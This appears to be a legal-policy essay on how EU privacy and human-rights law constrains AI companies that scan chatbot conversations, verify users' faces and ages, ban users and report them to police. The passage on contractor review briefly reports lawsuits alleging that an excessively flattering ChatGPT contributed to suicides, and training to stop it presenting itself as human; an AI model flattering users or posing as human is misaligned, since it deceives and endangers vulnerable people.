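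In 2018 and 2019, staff who checked the system's matches found that at least five out of six were wrong. The Court accepted that these errors limited the system's suitability but did not find it unsuitable, because the screening had identified some dangerous passengers. It added that suitability depended essentially on whether the human checks worked properly.

The digital rights network EDRi regretted the outcome in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). The suitability standard is low, since almost any search of an entire population will find somebody, but the Court set demanding requirements for human review. Staff may pass a match to the police only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. They need clear written criteria for their decisions, and the unit must document both the automated processing and the review. If the reviewer's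 conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

Passengers also need a way to challenge the result. They must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

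### Whether a classifier could meet these conditions

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court took this to exclude self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, "without human intervention or review". Most classifiers use machine learning. Engineers show a program many labelled examples of dangerous and harmless chats, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its scores match the labels. The weights then normally stay fixed until the company releases a new version. On a literal reading, such a classifier complies if people test and approve each version, but would not comply if it retrained itself every night on its own flags.

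The Court's other reason for the ban is that if nobody can tell why an AI program produced a match, a reviewer cannot check it properly and the passenger cannot challenge it in court. This concern is harder to address because it can also apply to a classifier with fixed weights. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023) considers the exact scope of the ban debatable but has no doubt that the Court insists on meaningful human involvement.

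Opacity matters less when a classifier flags a single chat, because a reviewer can read the nurse's question and judge it without knowing how the program scored it. An unusual flight booking, by contrast, may mean nothing to an officer who doesn't know why the program flagged it. But if a score combines months of behaviour across several accounts, the AI company's reviewer needs an explanation as much as the officer does.

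The criteria may not rely, even indirectly, on characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or health. The directive makes this easier for airline data by prohibiting the processing of sensitive information. AI conversations often contain such information, and a classifier could learn from past cases to associate a particular language or religion with danger. The company can test for this by changing only such details in thousands of sample chats and comparing the scores.

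The criteria must also include facts in a person's favour. A classifier that processes a whole conversation can apply such criteria better than a list of forbidden words. It can take account of the nurse's mention of her ward, for example, although someone planning a poisoning could falsely claim to be a nurse.

The biggest obstacle is the kind of data. The Court found that passenger screening respected the essence of privacy partly because the records concern air travel and do not give a full picture of anyone's life. The directive's list of data also includes a free-text field, "general remarks", which the Court found too vague and limited to the details listed beside it, such as the age and guardian of a child travelling alone. A chatbot conversation is almost entirely free text. If a law made AI companies screen conversations for the police, this part of the judgment would count heavily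 against it. The GDPR has no such rule for a company's own scanning, but a judge would still consider how much the free text reveals when weighing the company's interest against the user's.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. In an invented example, users have 100 million conversations, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous. The classifier detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second, independent check then keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

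| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |

The general formula for the first check is:

Share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier detects, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Improving detection would barely raise the share of correct flags, which would be only about 1% even if the classifier detected every dangerous conversation. For half the flags to be correct after a single check, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

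Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, which epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* applies to passenger screening in Austria. According to figures published by EDRi, the Austrian unit received 7,633,867 records over at most a little more than three months in early 2019, and its computers produced about 490 hits a day. The hits amounted to less than 1% of the records, but staff still had hundreds of matches to check every day.

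The classifier in the example would probably pass the suitability step because it finds most of the dangerous conversations. But its flags are far less reliable than the airline matches, up to one in six of which were correct, so suitability would depend even more on what happens after a flag. If the company closed an account after every flag, it would punish about 105 harmless users for each dangerous one, assuming each flag concerned a different person.

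False alarms also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If they occurred at random in 1 of every 1,000 harmless conversations, someone with 1,000 such conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, most users would probably never receive one, while nurses, crime writers and security researchers would receive many. A system that looks for repeated flags could then wrongly classify a nurse's work-related questions as a pattern of misuse.

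Having a person review every flag protects these users from losing their accounts, but it means someone reads about 100,000 harmless conversations. The Court noticed a milder form of this problem in the airline case, where false matches led staff to examine innocent passengers' records closely. Reviewing all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours, so reviewers would be under pressure and may simply accept the program's flags.

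An automated second check would reduce the number of harmless conversations that people read to about 1,000 and the review time to about 160 hours. It would also discard about 48 dangerous conversations that the classifier had caught. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how serious the danger is. A company screening for fake reviews should accept it readily, but one screening for conversations about nerve agents might prefer to have people read more of them.

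The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two programs trained on the same examples may both wrongly flag the nurse's question. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 20,000 harmless conversations would stay flagged, and only 4% of the remaining flags would be correct. The company could make the checks more independent by giving the second one more information, such as the account's history, but that would intrude further on the user's privacy.

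Letting a program discard a flag without human review is compatible with the Court's reasoning, because a discarded flag leads to no action against anyone. But the company must also delete the flag. Otherwise it could keep about 99,000 harmless conversations for up to two years because of flags that its second check had rejected.

### Who reads the conversations

AI companies also have people read conversations that no classifier has flagged. In September, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI contractors rate ChatGPT's answers and sometimes read whole conversations. Internal documents show that the contractors help train the chatbot to flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

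OpenAI tries to remove personal information first with a program called Privacy Filter. Constantin notes that, according to OpenAI's own description, the program can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. Anthropic told reporters that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only for users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, although those working on personalised AI may see some of it.

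Reading chats to rate the AI's answers has a different justification from safety review. A safety reviewer would read the nurse's chat because a classifier had flagged it as a possible threat to someone. A contractor who rates answers may read the chat of someone nobody suspects of anything, so the danger of poisoners or hackers cannot justify it. The company could use a sample of anonymous chats from people who have agreed to this use.

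The two purposes overlap when the model may be harmful. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT contributed to several suicides, so teaching it to flatter less is partly safety work. But contractors can judge whether an answer is too flattering without knowing the user's name or seeing a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them.

Safety reviewers may eventually need to identify the user, but rarely at the start. A company could show the first reviewer only the flagged passage and enough context to judge it. If the passage still looked suspicious, the reviewer would see the rest of the conversation. Someone else would look up the account only after the reviewer confirmed a breach. In the example, if the reviewers made no mistakes, the company would have to identify only about 900 users after the second check.

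An access log like Anthropic's deters misuse only if someone outside the review team examines it. The Court required something similar for passenger screening, where the data protection officer and the national authority must be able to inspect the records, criteria and databases.

### Safeguards from *Big Brother Watch*

British intelligence agencies intercepted international communications in bulk, filtered them with search terms called selectors, and let analysts read some of the results. Campaigners and journalists challenged the system after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed it in 2013. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but required "end-to-end safeguards" that become stricter as the search narrows.

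The European Court of Human Rights did not consider intercepting a message and immediately discarding it a particularly significant interference. In its view, the intrusion grows when an agency selects someone's messages and is greatest when an analyst reads them. A chatbot provider that scans a conversation and keeps nothing could rely on this reasoning.

The Court of Justice is stricter, since it treated automated analysis of everyone's data as particularly serious in itself. It also requires separate justifications for storing data and accessing it, whereas the European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch*, no longer treats access as "a separate and further interference" (Information Law and Policy Centre, *Not So Grand*, 2021). An AI company should plan for the stricter approach because the Charter can protect people more than the Convention does.

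The judges unanimously found that the British system violated the right to private life, according to the press release European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021). It had three basic defects:

- No independent body approved the interception. Officials inside the agency checked each application, but only a government minister could issue the warrant, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded.
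- Applications for a warrant did not state which categories of selectors the agency would use.
- Analysts could search for a particular person, for example by email address, without getting approval within the agency first.

Neerhut and Hutson explain in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law* that the court also added to its list of minimum safeguards. National law must now provide for independent supervision during surveillance and independent review afterwards.

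An AI company does not need a warrant to run a classifier on its own service, but it could correct similar defects there. Someone outside the safety team, such as the data protection officer, could approve a written list of the kinds of misuse each classifier is meant to detect. Adding "political extremism" to a list of only weapons and fraud would then require a new approval. The company could also require a second person's approval before an investigator starts monitoring a particular account, because such monitoring resembles an analyst's search for a named individual.

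The British system also violated journalists' right to protect their sources, as Voorhoof (2021) explains. A journalist may ask a chatbot to summarise a source's documents, and a classifier could flag them because they describe a crime. The company often won't know that the user is a journalist until a reviewer begins reading, so it would need a rule requiring reviewers to stop once they realise this and refer the case to a few senior staff.

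### Users who lose their accounts

Article 22 of the GDPR limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The main case on it again concerns SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but cited trade secrecy when she asked how it had weighed the factors. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

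The CJEU (2023) disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company violates it even if nobody complains.

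A later commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises that the ruling depended on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The same question would arise if an AI company's reviewers almost always closed an account when the classifier recommended it. In the example above, a careful reviewer would reject more than 99% of the classifier's flags, or about half of those that survived the second check. A company whose reviewers uphold nearly every flag would have to show that its classifier is exceptionally good and that the reviewers do more than confirm its results.

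Losing a chatbot account does not always have a significant effect. The student who asked for fake restaurant reviews can open an account with another company, but a developer whose business depends on one provider's models may lose their income. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivations of several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud as automated decisions, because staff had done little more than a symbolic check.

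Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. No law specifically authorises AI companies to ban users automatically, and a company would struggle to show that it could not perform its contract with the user if a person reviewed the decision. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, users can demand human intervention, state their case and challenge the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health information.

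The safest solution is for a person to make the final decision. If a classifier detects an attack in progress, the company can still act quickly by refusing the request or suspending the account for a few hours until a reviewer has looked at it. Either step is less likely to have a significant effect than a permanent ban.

Users can appeal effectively only if they know what led to the decision. A notice that mentions only a "violation of our policies" would not help the nurse, who might not guess that her question about painkillers was the reason. She would need to know which rule the company applied, which conversation it relied on and whether a program made the decision. A different reviewer should hear the appeal, and the company should keep the conversation until the appeal ends.

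A detailed explanation can also teach an attacker how to avoid the classifier. *Ligue des droits humains* suggests a reasonable compromise in which the company could explain in general terms how its system works without publishing the exact criteria, as long as a court could examine them later. If notice would endanger an investigation, the company could delay it until the danger had passed.

### The EU's temporary law on scanning messages

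EU lawmakers have already set conditions for companies that voluntarily scan private communications. In 2021 they created a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule so that messaging and email services could search for images of child sexual abuse and for adults grooming children.

The 2021 law required companies to use the least intrusive technology available. Programs that scanned text had to be limited to detecting patterns that pointed to abuse, without being able to work out the substance of what people wrote. Companies had to assess the risks, consult their data protection authority, tell users about the scanning and offer a way to complain. A person had to confirm any newly detected image or suspected grooming before the company reported it to the police. Companies could keep data about suspected abuse for at most 12 months and had to publish annual reports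 that included their error rates.

The exception expired on 3 April 2026 while the EU institutions were still negotiating a permanent law. On 23 July the member states accepted the European Parliament's amendments and approved a renewal until 3 April 2028, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). By then, messaging companies had been without the exception for almost 16 weeks. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the renewed law excludes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

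Supporters have a strong case that scanning finds serious crimes. EUbusiness says companies' reports are often the only way to discover abuse, and that reports of new material increased more than 200-fold over three years, which it attributes to the misuse of AI. These figures show how serious the problem is, but not how many innocent people's messages the programs flag. In 2023 the European Commission said it lacked the data to say definitively whether the law was proportionate.

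The permanent law has caused more controversy because the Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan. The EU's data protection authorities objected that such orders could expose everyone's communications to scanning. By 2025 negotiators had replaced the orders with a duty to reduce risks, and voluntary scanning was one possible way to meet it. TechGDPR's *A Delicate Balance* questions whether scanning remains voluntary if a company must reduce its risks.

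The temporary law probably does not apply to a private conversation between one user and a chatbot, because the confidentiality rule to which it makes an exception probably does not apply either. If so, an AI company does not need the exception, but it also does not have to follow the law's safeguards. Although the law's 12-month retention limit covers some of the most serious crimes, it is half the two years that Anthropic may keep flagged text.

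Error rates would be at least as useful for chatbots as for messaging services. Companies find many known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, which rarely produces a false match, whereas a chatbot classifier has to interpret what someone meant. An AI company could publish how many conversations it flagged, how many flags its reviewers rejected and how many bans it reversed on appeal. It could also test the classifier on artificial dangerous conversations to estimate how many real ones the classifier misses. A random sample of real chats would contain too few dangerous conversations for this, only about one in 100,000 if the rate in the example were correct.

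## Faces, voices and other identifiers that recognise a user

A company that has banned a man who asked how to release a nerve agent may want to recognise him by his face or voice if he returns under another name. The GDPR has stricter rules for faces and voices when a computer uses them to identify someone, partly because people cannot change their faces after a data breach.

### What counts as biometric data

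Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification.

Because of the first condition, a photograph is not automatically biometric data. Suppose the nurse in Lyon takes a selfie for an identity check. While the company only stores it, the selfie is ordinary personal data. If software then measures her face and converts the result into a list of numbers, that list, called a face template, is biometric data. Two pictures of the same person produce similar lists, so the software can compare her selfie with her passport photo and report a match if the lists are close enough.

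The words "allow or confirm" in the definition cover two operations. A system can compare the nurse's face with her own passport to confirm who she is, or with a list of thousands of people, which could reveal who she is even if she has not given a name.

| Identifier | Biometric data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie for an identity check | Depends on use | It is an ordinary photo until software extracts a template |
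| Face template | Yes, if it can distinguish one person from others | Software uses it to match faces |
| Voice recording | Depends on use | It is ordinary personal data until software measures the voice to recognise the speaker |
| Voiceprint | Yes, if it can distinguish one speaker from others | It is the equivalent of a face template for the voice |
| Typing rhythm | Depends on use and accuracy | It is behavioural, but may only show that a human is typing |
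| Writing style | Unsettled | It may narrow the field to a few people without identifying one |
| Device fingerprint | No | It describes a phone or browser, not a person's body or behaviour |
| Age estimate from behaviour | No | It puts the user in an age group with millions of others |

The Strasbourg Court treated voices similarly in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001). Police had secretly recorded two suspects at a police station so an expert could compare their voices with an earlier recording. The suspects were only answering formal questions, but the Court still found an interference with their private lives because the police made a permanent record and analysed it to identify them.

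Writing style is the hardest identifier to classify, and it matters to AI companies because every conversation contains a sample of it. A program could compare a new user's phrasing and spelling mistakes with those of people the company has banned. Writing is arguably a behavioural characteristic, so the comparison would produce biometric data if it could reliably identify one person. A weaker program that could only narrow the author down to 500 people would not meet the definition. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether writing style can be biometric data.

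Data that are not biometric can still single someone out. A device fingerprint combines details such as the browser version, screen size and settings, and the combination may be rare enough to identify one device. The GDPR covers device fingerprints because a company can use them to treat a user differently without learning their name.

Estimating someone's age from a selfie is a borderline case. If the software outputs only an age and discards the image, the company has a good argument that it identified nobody. That argument fails if the software also compares the selfie with an identity document.

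### Whether removing the name is enough

A company might store a face template under a random code and claim that it no longer holds personal data. The Court of Justice dealt with coded data in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of names.

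The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that the comments related to their authors because an opinion expresses a person's thinking. But coded data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), Deloitte could treat the data as anonymous only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information. eucrim notes that the comments could remain personal data for the Board, which had collected them, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

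An AI company that keeps both the coded templates and the list linking codes to accounts is in the same position as the Board. This is still true when an outside firm holds the records, if the company can look them up. Persona, a verification firm, holds the documents and selfies from Anthropic's identity checks, but Anthropic can open the records through Persona's platform. Anthropic accepts in *Identity verification on Claude* that it is the controller of these data.

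Face templates are also harder to anonymise than written comments. If a company receives a template without a name and has compatible software, it can recognise the person as soon as it photographs the same face. If AI companies shared a list of banned users' templates, they would do so to recognise those people, so removing the names would not take the list outside the GDPR.

### Why legitimate interests are not enough

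Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of health data and other sensitive information, including biometric data that a company processes "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. The company can rely on legitimate interests as its legal ground for such processing, but it also needs one of the article's ten exceptions.

Explicit consent is the easiest exception for companies to use, but consent must be a free choice and the user can withdraw it. The exception for legal claims could let a company keep the result of a face check during a lawsuit over a ban, but it hardly lets the company scan every new user in case a dispute arises. The exception for data that people have obviously made public does not help much, since someone who posts a holiday photo has not published a template of their face. As with health data, a substantial public interest counts only if EU or national law provides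 for it.

The police work under a different rule from companies. As the Court explained in a case about Bulgarian police records, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-205/21* (2023), the directive on police data allows the processing of sensitive data where it is strictly necessary and the law provides for it with safeguards, while the GDPR starts from a general prohibition. A police force with a suitable law may therefore be allowed to process sensitive data when a company with an equally good reason may not, even if both are trying to stop the same attack. The difference arises because a legislature has defined the powers of the police but not those of the company.

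The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus included a new exception for confirming a person's identity when the biometric data, or the means needed to check them, are under that person's sole control. The exception could cover a biometric template stored only on a user's phone, but it could not cover a company's own list of banned faces.

### Court rulings on fingerprints, DNA and faces

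The main proportionality rulings on biometric data concern public authorities, which can compel people in ways a company can't. The rulings still show what makes biometric identification more or less intrusive.

*S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) is the leading case on keeping unconvicted people's data. S. was arrested at 11 for attempted robbery and later acquitted. Michael Marper was charged with harassing his partner, but prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. The police kept both people's fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles indefinitely. They could do the same to anyone they suspected of a recordable offence, regardless of the person's age or how minor the offence was.

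The British government argued that the two applicants had suffered little harm, since the records would matter only if they matched evidence from a future crime. The Strasbourg Court rejected this because storage alone affects private life. It considered cell samples the most intrusive because they contain genetic and health information, but it also objected to the indefinite storage of fingerprints. It was concerned about stigma too, because the police treated people entitled to the presumption of innocence like convicted offenders. The judges unanimously found a violation. In *Gaughran* and *NG*, the two European courts later rejected indiscriminate storage even for people with convictions.

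The Bulgarian case, C-205/21, concerned whose data the police may collect in the first place. Prosecutors accused V. S. of belonging to a criminal group involved in tax fraud. She refused to provide fingerprints, photographs and a DNA sample, which Bulgarian law required from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The Court of Justice held that such systematic collection is unlawful unless the authorities must show in each case that it is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. The category of offences was so broad that it covered most accused people, regardless of how serious the accusation was or whether they had a criminal record.

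The Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to suspects in March 2026. French police had detained a man for organising a demonstration without notice. He refused to be fingerprinted or photographed, and a court fined him €300 for refusing, although it acquitted him of the original offence. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026) explains that reasonable suspicion alone does not justify taking biometric data. The police must give clear reasons in each case, though these can be brief. EDRi's *Climate justice action repression vs EU data protection law* points out that the police can often identify someone less intrusively, such as by checking an identity card.

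The objection in these rulings is to collecting or keeping everyone's data automatically. They do not ban police databases. In November 2025 the Court accepted in a Czech case that police may decide to keep a suspect's biometric and genetic data, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets law governing retention*.

A measure that covers the whole population can be lawful if each person keeps their own data. The city of Wiesbaden refused a German citizen's request for an identity card without fingerprints. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-61/22* (2024), the Court of Justice found the fingerprint requirement compatible with Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter. It considered a facial image alone less effective, since age, illness or surgery can change a face. SCC Online notes that the fingerprints may be stored only on the card, which the holder normally carries.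 The Court reasoned similarly about passports in *Schwarz*.

The Court nevertheless declared the identity card regulation invalid because lawmakers had used the wrong legal basis. It kept the rules in force until 31 December 2026 at the latest to give lawmakers time to replace them. The campaign group Digitalcourage objects in *ECJ ruling* that local authorities may keep the fingerprints for up to 90 days, during which hackers could steal them.

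Searching for a person by their face is more intrusive than checking a card. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. Police found pictures of this on Telegram and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. Days later they arrested him in the underground, apparently with the help of live facial recognition cameras. A court fined him for not giving notice of his one-man protest. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Strasbourg Court unanimously found violations of his privacy and freedom of expression. The judges considered such intrusive technology unjustified against a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody. They did not rule out facial recognition for serious crimes, but said its use requires detailed rules and strong safeguards.

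### Age and identity checks today

OpenAI uses behaviour to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds the user's stated age and patterns of use over time. An account that seems to belong to a minor stays open but gets extra protections, such as limits on violent or sexual role-play.

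An adult whom the program mistakes for a teenager can correct the error through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie and document within seven days of verification, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, including one who asked the company to "find a less invasive way".

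It is hard to say which method intrudes less. Estimating age from behaviour requires no face or document, but it involves analysing the conversations and habits of a very large number of users, and the estimate can change over time. A selfie involves more sensitive data but takes only a moment. OpenAI stops estimating a user's age once they have verified it, so users who dislike the continuing analysis can end it by submitting a selfie or document to Persona. They can also object to the analysis by email.

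An age check needs to be more accurate when a mistake has worse consequences. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) distinguishes services that give minors safer settings from those that block them. With safer settings, a service can adjust to a user's behaviour over time, and minors may have less reason to avoid the check if the settings don't spoil the service for them. OpenAI, which takes the first approach, can therefore justify starting with a rough estimate of a user's age. Anthropic requires its users to be at least 18, so an adult mistaken for a minor can lose their account.

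SQ Magazine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic may ask existing users to prove their age if they appear to be under 18. Users can do this through Yoti, a verification firm whose methods include estimating age from a selfie. New laws in some US states require app stores to verify age and pass the information to app developers. Anthropic explains in *Minimum age requirement access restriction* that it uses this information to enforce its age limit, so it does not itself need to examine the user's face.

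Anthropic also checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Users may have to show Persona a physical identity document and take a live selfie. The version of Anthropic's privacy policy effective from July 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas, lists "facial geometry templates" among the data the company may collect. Anthropic promises not to train models on identity data, but CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* notes that the policy gives no retention period for documents, selfies or templates. Anthropic's help page says that the company decides how long to keep the data, but doesn't state a period.

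Identity checks also control access to the more dangerous capabilities of Anthropic's models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on certain models for approved security work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of three tiers. They need an identity document and possibly a selfie. Organisations must also identify the person applying and show that their business exists. For the two higher tiers, they need evidence such as professional certifications, and Anthropic limits the number of approved users to 75 and 25. Biologists apply through a separate programme, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

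### A single check followed by deletion

Suppose an independent security researcher applies for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme. Persona compares her selfie with her passport, reports a match and deletes both images and the template within a week. The check is suitable because it makes applying with someone else's document much harder. It cannot reveal her intentions, so Anthropic also asks her to describe her work.

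The check could pass the necessity test if the model would give the applicant capabilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands. A passport alone would be less intrusive, but a remote reviewer could not easily tell whether it was hers. Anthropic doesn't need to repeat the face scan each time she logs in. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier requires login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key. These can help confirm that the approved person is still using the account.

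A full identity check is harder to justify if the company only wants to know whether someone is an adult. Confirmation that the person is over 18 would be enough, without a name or exact date of birth. OpenAI may receive the date of birth, which could be useful for a 17-year-old, whose account should change on their next birthday, but adds little for a 40-year-old.

The company would still need explicit consent for the biometric part, and the user would need a real choice. OpenAI lets a user who cannot take a selfie show an identity document instead, and an adult can generally keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. The choice is less free when a user appeals a ban. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that flagged users can appeal through an identity check. If the nurse had to choose between a face scan and losing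 an account she needed for work, her consent would be doubtful. The company could solve this by having a human reviewer consider the appeal without the scan, since the scan would not show whether her question about painkillers was dangerous.

OpenAI's seven-day limit is far shorter than the 90 days for which local authorities may keep fingerprints taken for identity cards. A week may still be longer than necessary, because a selfie has served its purpose once the check succeeds. OpenAI could defend keeping selfies for a few days by showing that Persona needs the time to correct errors or investigate forged documents. Anthropic has more to explain because its published documents do not commit it to any retention period. Deleting images promptly also limits how many a security incident can expose. The Next Web reports an incident in which about 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible,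 though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

A one-time face check before a user gets access to a dangerous capability would probably satisfy the GDPR if the user explicitly consents and has a genuine alternative, and the company promptly deletes the data. Routinely checking every chatbot user's face probably would not, because most users ask for nothing that requires the company to know who they are.

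### A lasting template for banned users

A company could instead keep the face templates of people it has banned and compare every new user's face with them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing this in its published explanations of identity checks.

There is a serious safety argument for such a list. Ordinary account details mainly identify an account rather than the person the ban applies to, so if the man who asked about nerve agents returns under another name, the company may treat him as a new customer and lose what its reviewers had learned about him. A face changes slowly, so a template could connect the two accounts when nothing else does, and for a threat of this kind even one match might save many lives.

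To recognise one banned user who returns, a company would have to scan a selfie from everyone who opens an account. It could reduce the intrusion by deleting the other users' face templates immediately after the comparison, but it would still have checked each of them against a list of suspected offenders. This is closer to the search in *Glukhin* than to the fingerprints stored on identity cards in C-61/22, although the company would not be following anyone through a city.

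False matches would also be a problem. Suppose the list contains 1,000 people, ten million new users join, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. About 10,000 new users would match someone on the list by mistake. If 100 banned people also returned and the software recognised all of them, only about 1% of the matches would be correct. With 100,000 people on the list, about 950,000 new users would be wrongly matched. Adding every spammer would therefore make the list much less useful for finding the few people who are dangerous.

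Article 9 is an even more basic obstacle. A banned person can refuse consent or withdraw it, and new users do not consent freely if they have no other way to open an account. Unless EU or national law permits it, a company would probably have no valid exception for keeping and searching the templates.

If lawmakers permitted such a list, the rulings on police databases suggest what limits it would need. *S. and Marper* counts against including people whom a reviewer has cleared and against keeping entries indefinitely. C-205/21 and the 2026 French case suggest that a person should decide on each entry, give reasons and show why other identifiers are not enough. A classifier's flag could not be enough, since even reasonable suspicion is not enough for the police. The law could restrict the list to confirmed, grave threats and require a periodic review of each entry. Lawmakers would also have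 to justify scanning new users, perhaps by limiting the scans to people who apply for the most dangerous capabilities.

A company can use several less intrusive methods without waiting for such a law. It can restrict dangerous capabilities to verified people. Anthropic does this with Mythos and Fable, which share an underlying model, by giving Fable stronger safeguards. A banned person who opened a new ordinary account would face those safeguards again. The company could refuse his request about nerve agents without recognising him, although it might miss a pattern that only his earlier conversations would reveal.

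If the company already checks identity documents, it could keep a coded version of a banned person's document number and compare it with those of later applicants. Comparing exact numbers produces far fewer false matches than comparing faces, and a document number is not biometric data. The coded number would still be personal data, though, and some countries have special rules for national identity numbers. The record would also become less useful once the document expired. For ordinary accounts, the company could keep a few account or device identifiers for a limited time and have a person review any match before closing the new account.

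To recognise a returning banned user by their face, a company has to store that person's facial template itself. Identity cards avoid this because people who want to prove who they are can carry their own template and present it, but someone hiding an earlier ban has no reason to do so. The Court did not have to approve this kind of storage by the company in either *Schwarz* or C-61/22.

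## Passing conversations to the police

A company may send a user's conversation to the police on its own initiative, because a law requires it, or because an authority has demanded it. The table shows that a different body would have to justify the disclosure in each case, even if the police received the same conversation, such as the Lyon nurse's question about painkillers.

| How the police obtain the conversation | Who decides | Main test | Who must justify the interference |
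|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | The company | The GDPR, read in light of the Charter | The company |
| Report required by law | The legislature creates the duty and the company applies it | Article 52(1) of the Charter for the law; the GDPR for what the company sends | The EU or the member state for the duty; the company for how it applies it |
| Demand for stored data | A court, prosecutor or other authority | The Charter and the Convention, with independent review before serious access | The authority, and the state whose law it uses |

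The best-known dispute is about a voluntary report that OpenAI decided not to make.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a Canadian user's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave this account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 (O’Leary, 2026).

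Sixteen days before the letter, the user had attacked Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that employees had considered alerting the police months earlier.

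OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and a direct contact point for the Canadian police. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun several months earlier to revise its criteria for reporting users. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI may consider a user an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if the company discovered it today. She did not say in her letter whether OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned.

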